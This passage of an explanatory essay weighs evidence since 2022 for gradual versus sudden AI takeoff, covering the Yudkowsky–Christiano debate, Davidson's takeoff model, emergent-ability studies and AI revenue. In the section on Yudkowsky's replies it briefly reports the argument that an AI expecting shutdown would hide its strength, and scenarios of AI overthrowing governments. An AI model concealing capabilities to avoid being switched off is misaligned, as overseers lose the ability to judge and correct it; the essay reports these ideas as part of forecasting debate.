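# AI Progress Since 2022 as Evidence for Gradual or Sudden Takeoff

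## What gradual and sudden takeoff predicted before ChatGPT

AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable than people. Those who expect a gradual takeoff think AI will transform the world in visible stages before it becomes vastly superhuman. Those who expect a sudden takeoff think the decisive rise in capability will come quickly, in a world that earlier AI has changed little. Older texts call gradual takeoff "slow" or "soft", and sudden takeoff "fast", "hard" or "FOOM".

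The blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains why the disagreement matters in practice. In a gradual takeoff, governments and researchers can see what is happening, test AI that is slightly below human level, and correct some of their mistakes. The outcome then depends on the usual messy competition among states and firms. In a sudden takeoff, the safety work has to be ready beforehand, whoever builds human-level AI first may control what follows, and most people may still think it is thirty years away when it happens.

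Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who expected a gradual takeoff and people who expected a sudden one have cited the same events as support. Whether those events support either view depends on what each side had predicted beforehand. By 2022, the gradualists had a numerical test, while their opponents had mainly described how takeoff would end.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI takeoff would be gradual or sudden on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions built on one another for decades and no single moment changed everything. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years. Hanson also expected the first human-like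 AIs to be uploaded human brains, which machine learning soon made look less likely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over as the chief defender of gradual takeoff with a 2018 essay, though according to Alexander, he still gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

### Four questions under one name

"Takeoff speed" covers at least four distinct questions. The first is how fast AI capability rises, in months or years. The second is whether there is a discontinuity, a jump well above what the earlier trend on the same measure predicted. The third is how much AI changes the economy before it is vastly superhuman. The fourth is how long AI stays within the human range, from the ability of a weak human performer to that of the best one.

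Progress can be fast without any jump, as when a quantity grows tenfold every year, and it can also jump once and then be slow for a decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs only by how long they last. As the research group AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By this measure, the "slow" takeoff that Christiano defended, which takes a few years, is moderate, and so are some of the takeoffs Yudkowsky considered possible. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined their debate in 2021, pointed out that Yudkowsky had allowed for AI to go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours or in a couple of years, and that a couple of years was roughly Christiano's own view.

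AI's capabilities and its economic effects can also grow at different speeds. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". For example, an AI might become able to design a drug in an hour while regulators still take years to approve it.

In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that one of their main disagreements was over how quickly AI would pass through the range of human ability. Christiano expected it to do so slowly on many tasks, and he understood Yudkowsky to imply that AI would go quickly from much worse than people to much better. Yudkowsky's older claim that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on any wide scale of minds is relevant here, as is the bet the two men made about the International Mathematical Olympiad, though neither could be checked until later.

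None of these questions is about timelines, meaning when AI of a given level arrives. The word "slow" blurs the difference. A 2024 post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, objected that people had come to use it for a takeoff that might be quicker than a "fast" one. This usage goes back to Christiano's essay, which argued that a slower takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because weak AI already matters. Yudkowsky considered this a sleight of hand. He argued that the effects come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and may well come at a later date.

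### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano gave gradual takeoff a testable economic definition, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output now grows about 2.8% a year, which doubles it in about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. The gradual view therefore predicts that the economy will spend years growing about seven times as fast as it does today before it doubles in a single year.

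The reasoning behind the test is that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would be easier to build and still extremely useful, so someone will build and sell it first. Christiano argued that if a firm could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another firm could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable one that still transformed the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

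He applied the same reasoning to an intelligence explosion, the self-reinforcing process in which AI improves AI research and so produces better AI. He argued that some AI will be mediocre at this before any AI is great at it. In the 2021 exchange he sketched a pattern in which AI output takes about a year to double while people do the research, then six months as AI takes over, then three. Growth would accelerate sharply, but the start of the acceleration would be visible.

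Christiano said the best argument against gradual takeoff was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. The two species have closely related brains, but only humans have built spaceships. Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase changed little, while the second gave humans control of the planet. The speed of the change makes the comparison worse for gradualists. Modern people evolved from chimp-like ancestors in seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian, which corresponds, in a forced analogy, to about one year of AI research since 1955.

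Christiano answered that evolution had never been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a great deal of unused potential. He argued that AI companies, by contrast, would constantly look for usefulness and take such gains as soon as they could. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that forgot to have a sales department. Its sales jump from nearly nothing to millions when it opens one, but only because the chief executive had overlooked something obvious for years.

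This argument weakens the chimpanzee case as evidence, and Alexander came to think that the case deserved little weight. But the argument depends on companies knowing how to improve general intelligence. If general intelligence requires some ingredient that nobody has identified, commercial demand will not produce a partial version of it on schedule.

The test also depends less on smooth growth than it appears to. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year from 1/81 to 3, total output runs 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2, 4. The first one-year doubling is the last step, from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, output grows from 1.01 to 2, which becomes a full doubling if human output also grows slightly, so this case barely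 passes the test.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, because the total then rises from 1.125 to 2.25 in twelve months. When that doubling begins, total output is only about an eighth higher than it was four years earlier, far short of double. The takeoff therefore counts as sudden under Christiano's test, although the curve contains no jump. The test measures speed combined with prior economic change and cannot detect a discontinuity.

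### Yudkowsky's replies

On 14 September 2021 the two men began a conversation on the chat service Discord to find out exactly where they differed, and it continued, with interruptions, into November. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, an introduction for newcomers, summarises the gradual view as a steady ramp in investment and capability, by the end of which "the world already looks pretty crazy", and the sudden view as a phase change. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

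Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome was that world output would keep growing at an ordinary rate, perhaps 5% a year, until AI killed everyone. He expected this mainly because institutions would keep AI from speeding up growth. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay. Rich countries also restrict house-building and immigration, however large the gains from allowing them. An AI that can drive a car has to wait for permission to use the roads, but an AI capable of overthrowing governments would act without permission. Alexander adds another reason in support of Yudkowsky's view. An AI that expects people to switch it off if they learn how strong it is would do best to hide its strength, and the hidden ability would not show up in growth figures.

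Christiano replied that explosive growth would start in chips, data centres, factories, solar panels and robots, which are less tightly regulated than housing and medicine. Yudkowsky partly agreed. If chip production absorbed far more AI labour and quadrupled its share of the economy, he would count that as part of a takeoff, even if total output rose by only 10%. But he still thought the four-year doubling improbable because it required several things to happen together: someone had to invent AI of just the right strength, businesses had to adopt it widely, regulators had to let them, and no stronger AI could arrive for four years.

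Yudkowsky also denied that a device with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. For example, no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transaction volume the year before. He preferred the comparison to a nuclear pile, where growth depends on how many new fissions each fission sets off. If each sets off 0.999 on average, the reaction shrinks to about one part in 22,000 after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold, even though the two designs are almost identical. If an AI's improvements to itself behave like this, a system just below the threshold produces almost no growth, and its successor is uncontrollable.

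Christiano either did not believe in such a threshold or thought that AI would cross it while still weak. He proposed estimating how long any given AI would need to take off on its own, and guessed that this time would fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year. An AI that needed two years would therefore come before one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, and doubted only that it would come more than two years earlier. This is probably the closest they came to identifying what they really disagreed about, and the abilities of AI systems in 2021 provided no direct evidence on it.

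Yudkowsky said that whatever happened, someone would be able to look back, find a quantity that had risen smoothly, and declare the outcome unsurprising. He and Christiano disagreed about whether this had happened with Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, years before many people had expected it. Christiano said that Go programs had been gaining about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year since 1980, so passing the best human was no great leap. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had looked through the possible measures after the match and picked one that made progress look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph of this trend dated from 2014, two years before the match.

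As Christiano worked through the numbers for AlphaGo's successor, he raised his estimate of how far it was ahead of the trend from about five years to about ten. That is a large discontinuity on a measure fixed in advance. He defended his view by arguing that very few people had been working on Go, and that jumps become rarer as more money and more teams enter a field. The gradual prediction therefore applies to crowded, valuable areas of AI and allows for surprises in neglected ones. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive system might come from a neglected area, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

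Yudkowsky was right that a smooth curve drawn afterwards is weak evidence, and so is surprise reported afterwards by people who had not been following any curve. Naming the measure beforehand avoids both problems, and Christiano repeatedly asked for that. He forecast that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would start with an income below $10 million a year, which would then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. Christiano also proposed watching for a year of 10% growth in world output. Yudkowsky accepted that this would look much more like the gradual forecast coming true, provided that the growth clearly came from AI having become ubiquitous. Christiano said that big AI applications achieved by clever insights in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view.

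### A hidden score that triples every year

Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's point about hindsight with a hypothetical AI. Its ability has a true score that starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. In the year when the score goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper reporting that the AI seems to be improving on some benchmark (a standard test). In the year when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Later, somebody identifies the right score, plots it, and finds the same rate of progress throughout.

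The score triples in both years, but it rises by 10 points in one and 134 in the other. Only about sixteen months separate them, the time the score takes to climb from 15 to 66 at this rate. The whole history is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. If the human range on this scale ran from 70 to 150 (figures chosen only for illustration), the AI would pass through it in eight months.

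The score rises smoothly while its effects jump, and whether anyone sees the jump coming depends on how the score translates into usefulness. A gradualist would say that a system scoring 30 or 50 would already earn good money, so the intervening sixteen months would not be quiet. Someone on Yudkowsky's side would say that a score of 50 might be worth little more than 15 if the valuable tasks all require at least 70. The illustration cannot settle this, because the threshold is one of its assumptions. It does show that a straight line on a benchmark chart is consistent with both views as long as nobody knows which level of the benchmark matters.

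### Continuous progress in three years

In 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a detailed model by the researcher Tom Davidson of a takeoff that is both smooth and fast. The model came out after ChatGPT, but it describes the kind of takeoff that gradualists had defended before. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Progress in the model is driven by "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that automating all the tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them.

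In Davidson's model, the wait is short because AI that automates more tasks attracts more investment and speeds up the development of better hardware, both of which lead to more capable AI. Davidson also expected AI to automate much of AI research before it automated the wider economy. The model's median result was three years. At a steady rate, growing by a factor of 10,000 in three years means growing more than twentyfold a year, or doubling roughly every twelve weeks. Davidson personally put the chance of it taking less than three months at about one in ten, and the chance of it taking more than ten years at about one in five.

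In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart differ only slightly in height, but which nobody would want to ski down. According to the same essay, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after full automation.

Davidson's model assumes that capability follows effective compute, so it isn't evidence against jumps. It shows how fast takeoff could be even if progress is continuous. The model also poses a problem for Christiano's test. It measures takeoff by what AI could do, but firms need time to put AI to use. A four-year doubling of output may therefore not finish within a three-year takeoff, so the world could follow Davidson's smooth curve and still count as "fast" by the gradualists' own standard.

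### How much an observation counts

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event favours one view over its rival. It is the probability of the event if the first view is right, divided by its probability if the rival is right.

In an invented example, an AI's mark in an accountancy exam has risen by five points a year, and a new result is due. A gradualist gives an 80% chance that it will land close to the trend, and a believer in sudden takeoff gives 40%. If it does, the likelihood ratio is 80 to 40, or 2 to 1 in favour of gradual takeoff. That is one bit of evidence, since the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. A reader who began at even odds should then give gradual takeoff a probability of two thirds. If the mark instead lands well off the trend, which the two gave chances of 20% and 60%, the ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of sudden takeoff, or about 1.6 bits.

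Bits of evidence from separate observations add up only if the observations are independent, and ten exams taken by the same AI count as far fewer than ten independent observations.

A believer in sudden takeoff might instead decline to give 40%, because the view concerns what happens at the end and has nothing to do with accountancy exams. The sensible forecast is then the ordinary one, 80%, and the ratio is 1 to 1. Results on the trend, however many there are, favor neither side. Results off the trend don't either, so the believer cannot claim the next surprise as evidence. In 2021, Yudkowsky wanted AlphaGo to count for his view but offered few forecasts that could count against it, and Christiano's complaint about this was fair.

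If takeoff is sudden, however, the clearest evidence for it arrives during takeoff, when it is of little use. The table lists what each side had predicted by 2022 that observers would see before takeoff.

| Before takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| World output | A complete four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | Roughly ordinary growth until the end |
| Income from AI | Steady growth in many industries | No prediction |
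| Test scores | Few large jumps where many well-funded teams compete | Jumps possible; no prediction of where or when |
| AI's part in AI research | Research speeds up by stages, over years | No prediction short of the threshold; rapid compounding beyond it |
| Time in the human range | Years, on many tasks | No firm prediction; Yudkowsky could imagine three months or two years of "half-genius systems" |
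| Source of the decisive system | A crowded, heavily funded line of research | No prediction; a neglected sideline is possible |

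## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the dispute over emergent abilities, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It combined a new chat interface with mostly existing technology. OpenAI had fine-tuned it from a language model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. VentureBeat reported on launch day that OpenAI had announced a sister model, text-davinci-003, earlier that week. Developers could already build that model into their own software.

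ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both trained with human feedback. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took messages that the model had written in conversations with trainers, sampled several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them. It then trained a second model on these rankings and adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scored highly. This training makes a model much easier to use but seems to add little to its knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 averaged about the same score on multiple-choice exam questions with and without it.

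Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven describes ChatGPT as a tidier version of two-year-old technology and says OpenAI released it partly to collect feedback on its flaws. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," the OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus told Heaven.

According to the online notes *ChatGPT (Nov 2022)*, ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer product up to that time. There was no comparable jump in capability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The best language model from any other developer, Google's U-PaLM, scored 70.7%, but the public could not use it. GPT-3.5 was well ahead of Google's PaLM at writing short programs, scoring 48.1% to PaLM's 26.2%, but developers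 also had access to that skill.

Public attention jumped when ChatGPT was released, though capability hardly moved. This fits the gradualists' expectation that people would use weak AI widely long before anyone built a superhuman one. Whether people would also pay for it is a separate question, which began to be tested in 2023. The release fits less well with Christiano's claim that AI companies take useful gains as soon as they can. OpenAI had the underlying model for most of a year before it offered the public a chat window, and then it underestimated the demand. Still, the delay lasted only months, and OpenAI had overlooked a way of presenting its model rather than an ingredient of intelligence.

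### GPT-4's exam results

GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and this time capability did rise. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, making fewer than half as many errors as GPT-3.5. OpenAI showed people both models' replies to 5,214 prompts, and they preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them. The result that drew the most attention came from a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5.

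The marks behind those percentiles were 213 and 298 out of 400. A 40% increase in the mark moved the AI past about 80% of candidates because most human marks are close together. Percentiles therefore make steady progress look sudden. An AI whose mark rises at a constant rate stays below nearly everyone for a long time, then overtakes most people within one or two model generations.

GPT-4 made no such leap on other exams. Both models scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, around the 54th percentile. Both were below the 5th percentile in competitive programming on the site Codeforces, and GPT-4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on one school mathematics contest. A gradualist who expects AI to stay in the human range for a long time on many tasks could cite these uneven results.

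It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 was a discontinuity, because that depends on how far its performance exceeded the earlier trend for a given amount of computing power. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or the computing power used to train it.

### Readings at the time

Yudkowsky's reaction is the most informative, because it went against his own earlier picture. In an April 2023 interview, he said that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had been visualising. He said he had found it easier to imagine an AI with all the human capabilities than one with only some of them. He thereby conceded a point on one of the four questions about takeoff, how long AI stays in the human range. This doesn't affect the other three, since an AI could stay near human level for years and then improve very quickly.

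Other people took GPT-4 as a warning of sudden change. An open letter of March 2023, with more than 1,000 signatories from the technology industry, asked for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments. It called for a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", as quoted in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The signatories feared that the next model might do things nobody had foreseen, which is the sudden view applied to a single step in model size.

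Gradual takeoff also served as an argument for building AI sooner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sketched this reasoning in 2023, and later that year the post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructed it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) If developers hold back while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, somebody can later use the accumulated computing power all at once, and capability will jump. Building early uses up that surplus as it appears. Takeoff also then happens while only a handful of companies lead the field and can still coordinate. The post adds that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it, because researchers can by then experiment on very powerful systems.

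One reader replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company cannot simply choose a slow one. The post's two writers did not fully accept the argument either. The argument is narrower than accelerationism, the position that people should build AI as fast as possible, because it recommends speed only where speed makes the later stages slower.

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

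OpenAI had made some forecasts about GPT-4 before it finished training the model. The first concerned its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI assumed that loss depends on training compute C according to the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the company used. It fitted a, b and c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. GPT-4's final loss, which OpenAI measured on its own internal code, landed very close to the curve.

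Curves of this kind are shallow. With an illustrative exponent of −0.05, using 10,000 times as much compute removes only about 37% of the part of the loss that compute can remove. All the differences in ability between a very small model and GPT-4 therefore correspond to a modest, smooth decline in loss.

The second forecast was for something closer to a practical skill, GPT-4's performance on a set of Python programming problems called HumanEval. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that work. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

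The method works only on problems that every model, including the smallest, solves at least once in many attempts. It therefore cannot predict the abilities in dispute, which small models lack altogether. The GPT-4 Technical Report contains no advance forecast of the bar exam result and acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Earlier models had got worse with size on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

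OpenAI made both forecasts beforehand, so Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth curves found afterwards does not apply to them. They are good evidence that loss changes continuously with compute when the training method stays the same. But researchers had published such scaling laws in 2020, and a believer in sudden takeoff who knew of them would have made almost the same prediction, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 to 1. The two sides disagree instead about how abilities depend on loss.

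### The claim that abilities emerge

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance on such an ability stays near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

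On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, three families of models did no better than guessing when they had around 10 billion parameters, but far better when they had between 70 and 280 billion. Some techniques also helped only large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results only above about 100 billion parameters.

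The most telling case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 could not beat chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, so more scale was enough. This counts against treating a current failure as proof that AI needs a new idea, but it also means that a lack of improvement across past models gives little assurance that the next one won't improve.

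Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds are not fixed. Better training data can lower them. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla did well on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, while its Gopher had needed 280 billion, though the two models used similar amounts of compute.

If abilities do arrive this way, that is a problem for the gradual view. Gradualists expect few large jumps in crowded, well-funded fields, and language modeling was such a field by 2022. They also rely on being able to study slightly weaker AI before dangerous AI arrives, which helps much less if the weaker AI shows no sign of what is coming.

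### The scoring rule as the cause of the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and it gets credit only if all 20 are right. Its chance of getting credit is then its per-step accuracy raised to the 20th power.

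| Accuracy per step | Steps right out of 20, on average | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 1,000 such problems, a model at 80% would solve about a dozen, but a model at 60% would almost certainly solve none and would appear on a chart to have no ability.

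Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with a scaling law. If the loss per token (a word or part of a word) falls smoothly as a model grows, the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly. The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is then roughly p^L, which rises sharply when L is large. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), so a score based on that number has no sharp bend.

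*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that GPT-3 answered 1% of three-digit addition problems correctly with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits, with equal and independent chances of error, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Between the second model and the third, the score rises tenfold while the accuracy per digit roughly doubles. For each tenfold increase in model size, the accuracy per digit rises slightly more slowly in the second interval than in the first. These per-digit figures are only rough estimates, because a mistake in carrying affects the next digit and so real errors are not independent.

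To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-3 two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. The jump appeared when they marked answers as right or wrong, but improvement was smooth when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on right-or-wrong marking.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that produced many of the claimed cases of emergence. Over 92% of the cases fell under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a multiple-choice answer either full credit or none. Those rules are among the most common in BIG-Bench, so this share alone is weak evidence that the scoring caused the jumps. Stronger evidence came from rescoring LaMDA's results on multiple-choice tasks where its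 performance had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as correct only if the error fell below a cut-off.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of this in 2022. They wrote that strict scoring might hide gradual improvement, and showed that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss fell even while the scores stayed flat. But they considered the explanation incomplete because it did not predict the model size at which scores would start to rise, or explain why the intermediate steps of an answer would suddenly become better than random.

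Schaeffer told Stanford HAI in May 2023 that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The paper makes the narrower claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it does not rule out that language models can have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the notion of emergence. To see AGI coming, researchers would also need to know beforehand which smooth measure to watch and what value of it corresponds to AGI. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth measures for skills that larger models already had.

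Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict even when the task is known. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. As a model grows, the probability it assigns to the right answer might rise from 30% to 40%, but it would still fail if the probability of one wrong answer had risen to 45%. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how the probability of every option will change.

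### Jumps that survive a change of scoring rule

Later experiments found abrupt changes that smooth scoring does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models at different stages of training, using MMLU and a Chinese counterpart. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all stayed at the level of guessing until the model's loss fell below a certain value, then improved. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures, including statistics of the vocabulary a model uses, jump at the same point in training.

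Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified a mechanism for emergence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten runs at each size that differed only in their random starting values. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of this jump varied between runs. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did.

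The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence a prediction. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns from up to 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier version could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right words. In this small case, adding a missing ingredient made the model's other abilities useful for the task.

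Chance also affects comparisons between model sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden leap or a fairly smooth climb by chance. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error.

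They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its top layer to random values 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture that was one-tenth MMLU questions. Some versions learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while others scored near zero. A model three times as large reliably learned the format.

Zhao and colleagues present this as a challenge to both earlier camps, but it also has an implication for takeoff that they do not discuss. A company can afford only one full training run for its largest model, and a rival with the same budget might, by chance, get a different result. If many companies train models of similar size, some of them will acquire a new skill early and others late, so the industry as a whole will advance more smoothly than any single company. That supports Christiano's expectation that jumps shrink as more teams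 enter a field, though it is less reassuring if one early success is enough to decide the outcome.

By 2026, few researchers defended either simple position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some of the reported jumps but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly finds that well-chosen measures reduce irregular results without eliminating them. Barez and colleagues also describe experiments in which many attention heads each improved gradually but together produced a sudden gain.

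Skills remain much harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. The other 28 included some sudden breakthroughs, but also noisy results, tasks with no trend, and tasks where performance got worse with scale. Small differences in experimental set-up could also change the pattern. One test of common sense scaled cleanly in one study and erratically in another. One method that Barez and colleagues review forecasts whether a skill will have appeared in a model with up to four times the compute, whereas OpenAI extrapolated across a factor of 10,000 to predict GPT-4's loss.

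This evidence slightly favours the sudden view, since it shows that real thresholds exist and that people often fail to foresee them. But it is weak, because the clearest jumps come from models hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, on skills as narrow as copying a sequence, and a jump in one such skill can disappear when averaged with thousands of others.

### When only complete success counts

Even where a strict scoring rule creates the jump, it may be the right rule to use. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a payment to the wrong account has failed even if every other detail is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has such thresholds.

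In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task a model can finish, given its accuracy on each step. If each step succeeds with probability p and any error makes the whole task fail, the length at which the model succeeds half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p). At 90% accuracy per step, that is between six and seven steps. At 99% it is 69, and at 99.9% it is 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look like a plateau on an ordinary benchmark chart, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

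In practice, models that are not trained to reason before answering do even worse on long tasks than this formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The best model they tested this way, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by the 15th. This was partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect that largely disappeared in models trained to reason before answering.

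These results support the sudden view only if the tasks that matter have similar thresholds. Tasks vary greatly in length and in how much error they tolerate, so as accuracy per step improves, AI can do short tasks first and longer ones later, and the total value of its work can grow smoothly. People can also check the output, so a draft with 18 of 20 steps right is worth paying for if an expert can find the other two quickly. A gradualist can therefore accept every jump in the table above and still expect a gradual takeoff. The argument is weakest for work that nobody can usefully divide or correct along the way, such as the overthrow of governments in Yudkowsky's scenario, and perhaps AI research without human help.

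## AI revenue and economic growth as a test, from 2023

AI companies' revenue is a more direct test of gradual takeoff than benchmark scores, because customers pay only for work they can use. In a 2023 online discussion, Christiano argued that this revenue was already large enough to count as evidence for gradual takeoff, and complained that believers in sudden takeoff were not acknowledging it.

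Christiano assumed, as most people in the debate do, that growth will eventually become explosive. They disagree about how much AI will matter economically before then. On the gradual view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI can double world output in a single year. On the sudden view, they will earn less, but Christiano did not know how much less, so he allowed for anything from $10 million a year, which ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, just short of the gradual prediction.

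That range covers six factors of ten. Christiano spread the sudden view's probability evenly over them, so each one gets a sixth. If AI revenue reaches $1 billion a year and no takeoff has happened, two of the six are used up. The sudden view gave a probability of 4/6 to getting this far, while the gradual view treated it as practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 to 2 in favour of gradual takeoff. At $100 billion only two of the six remain, and the ratio is 3 to 1. In general, with revenue of R dollars a year, it is

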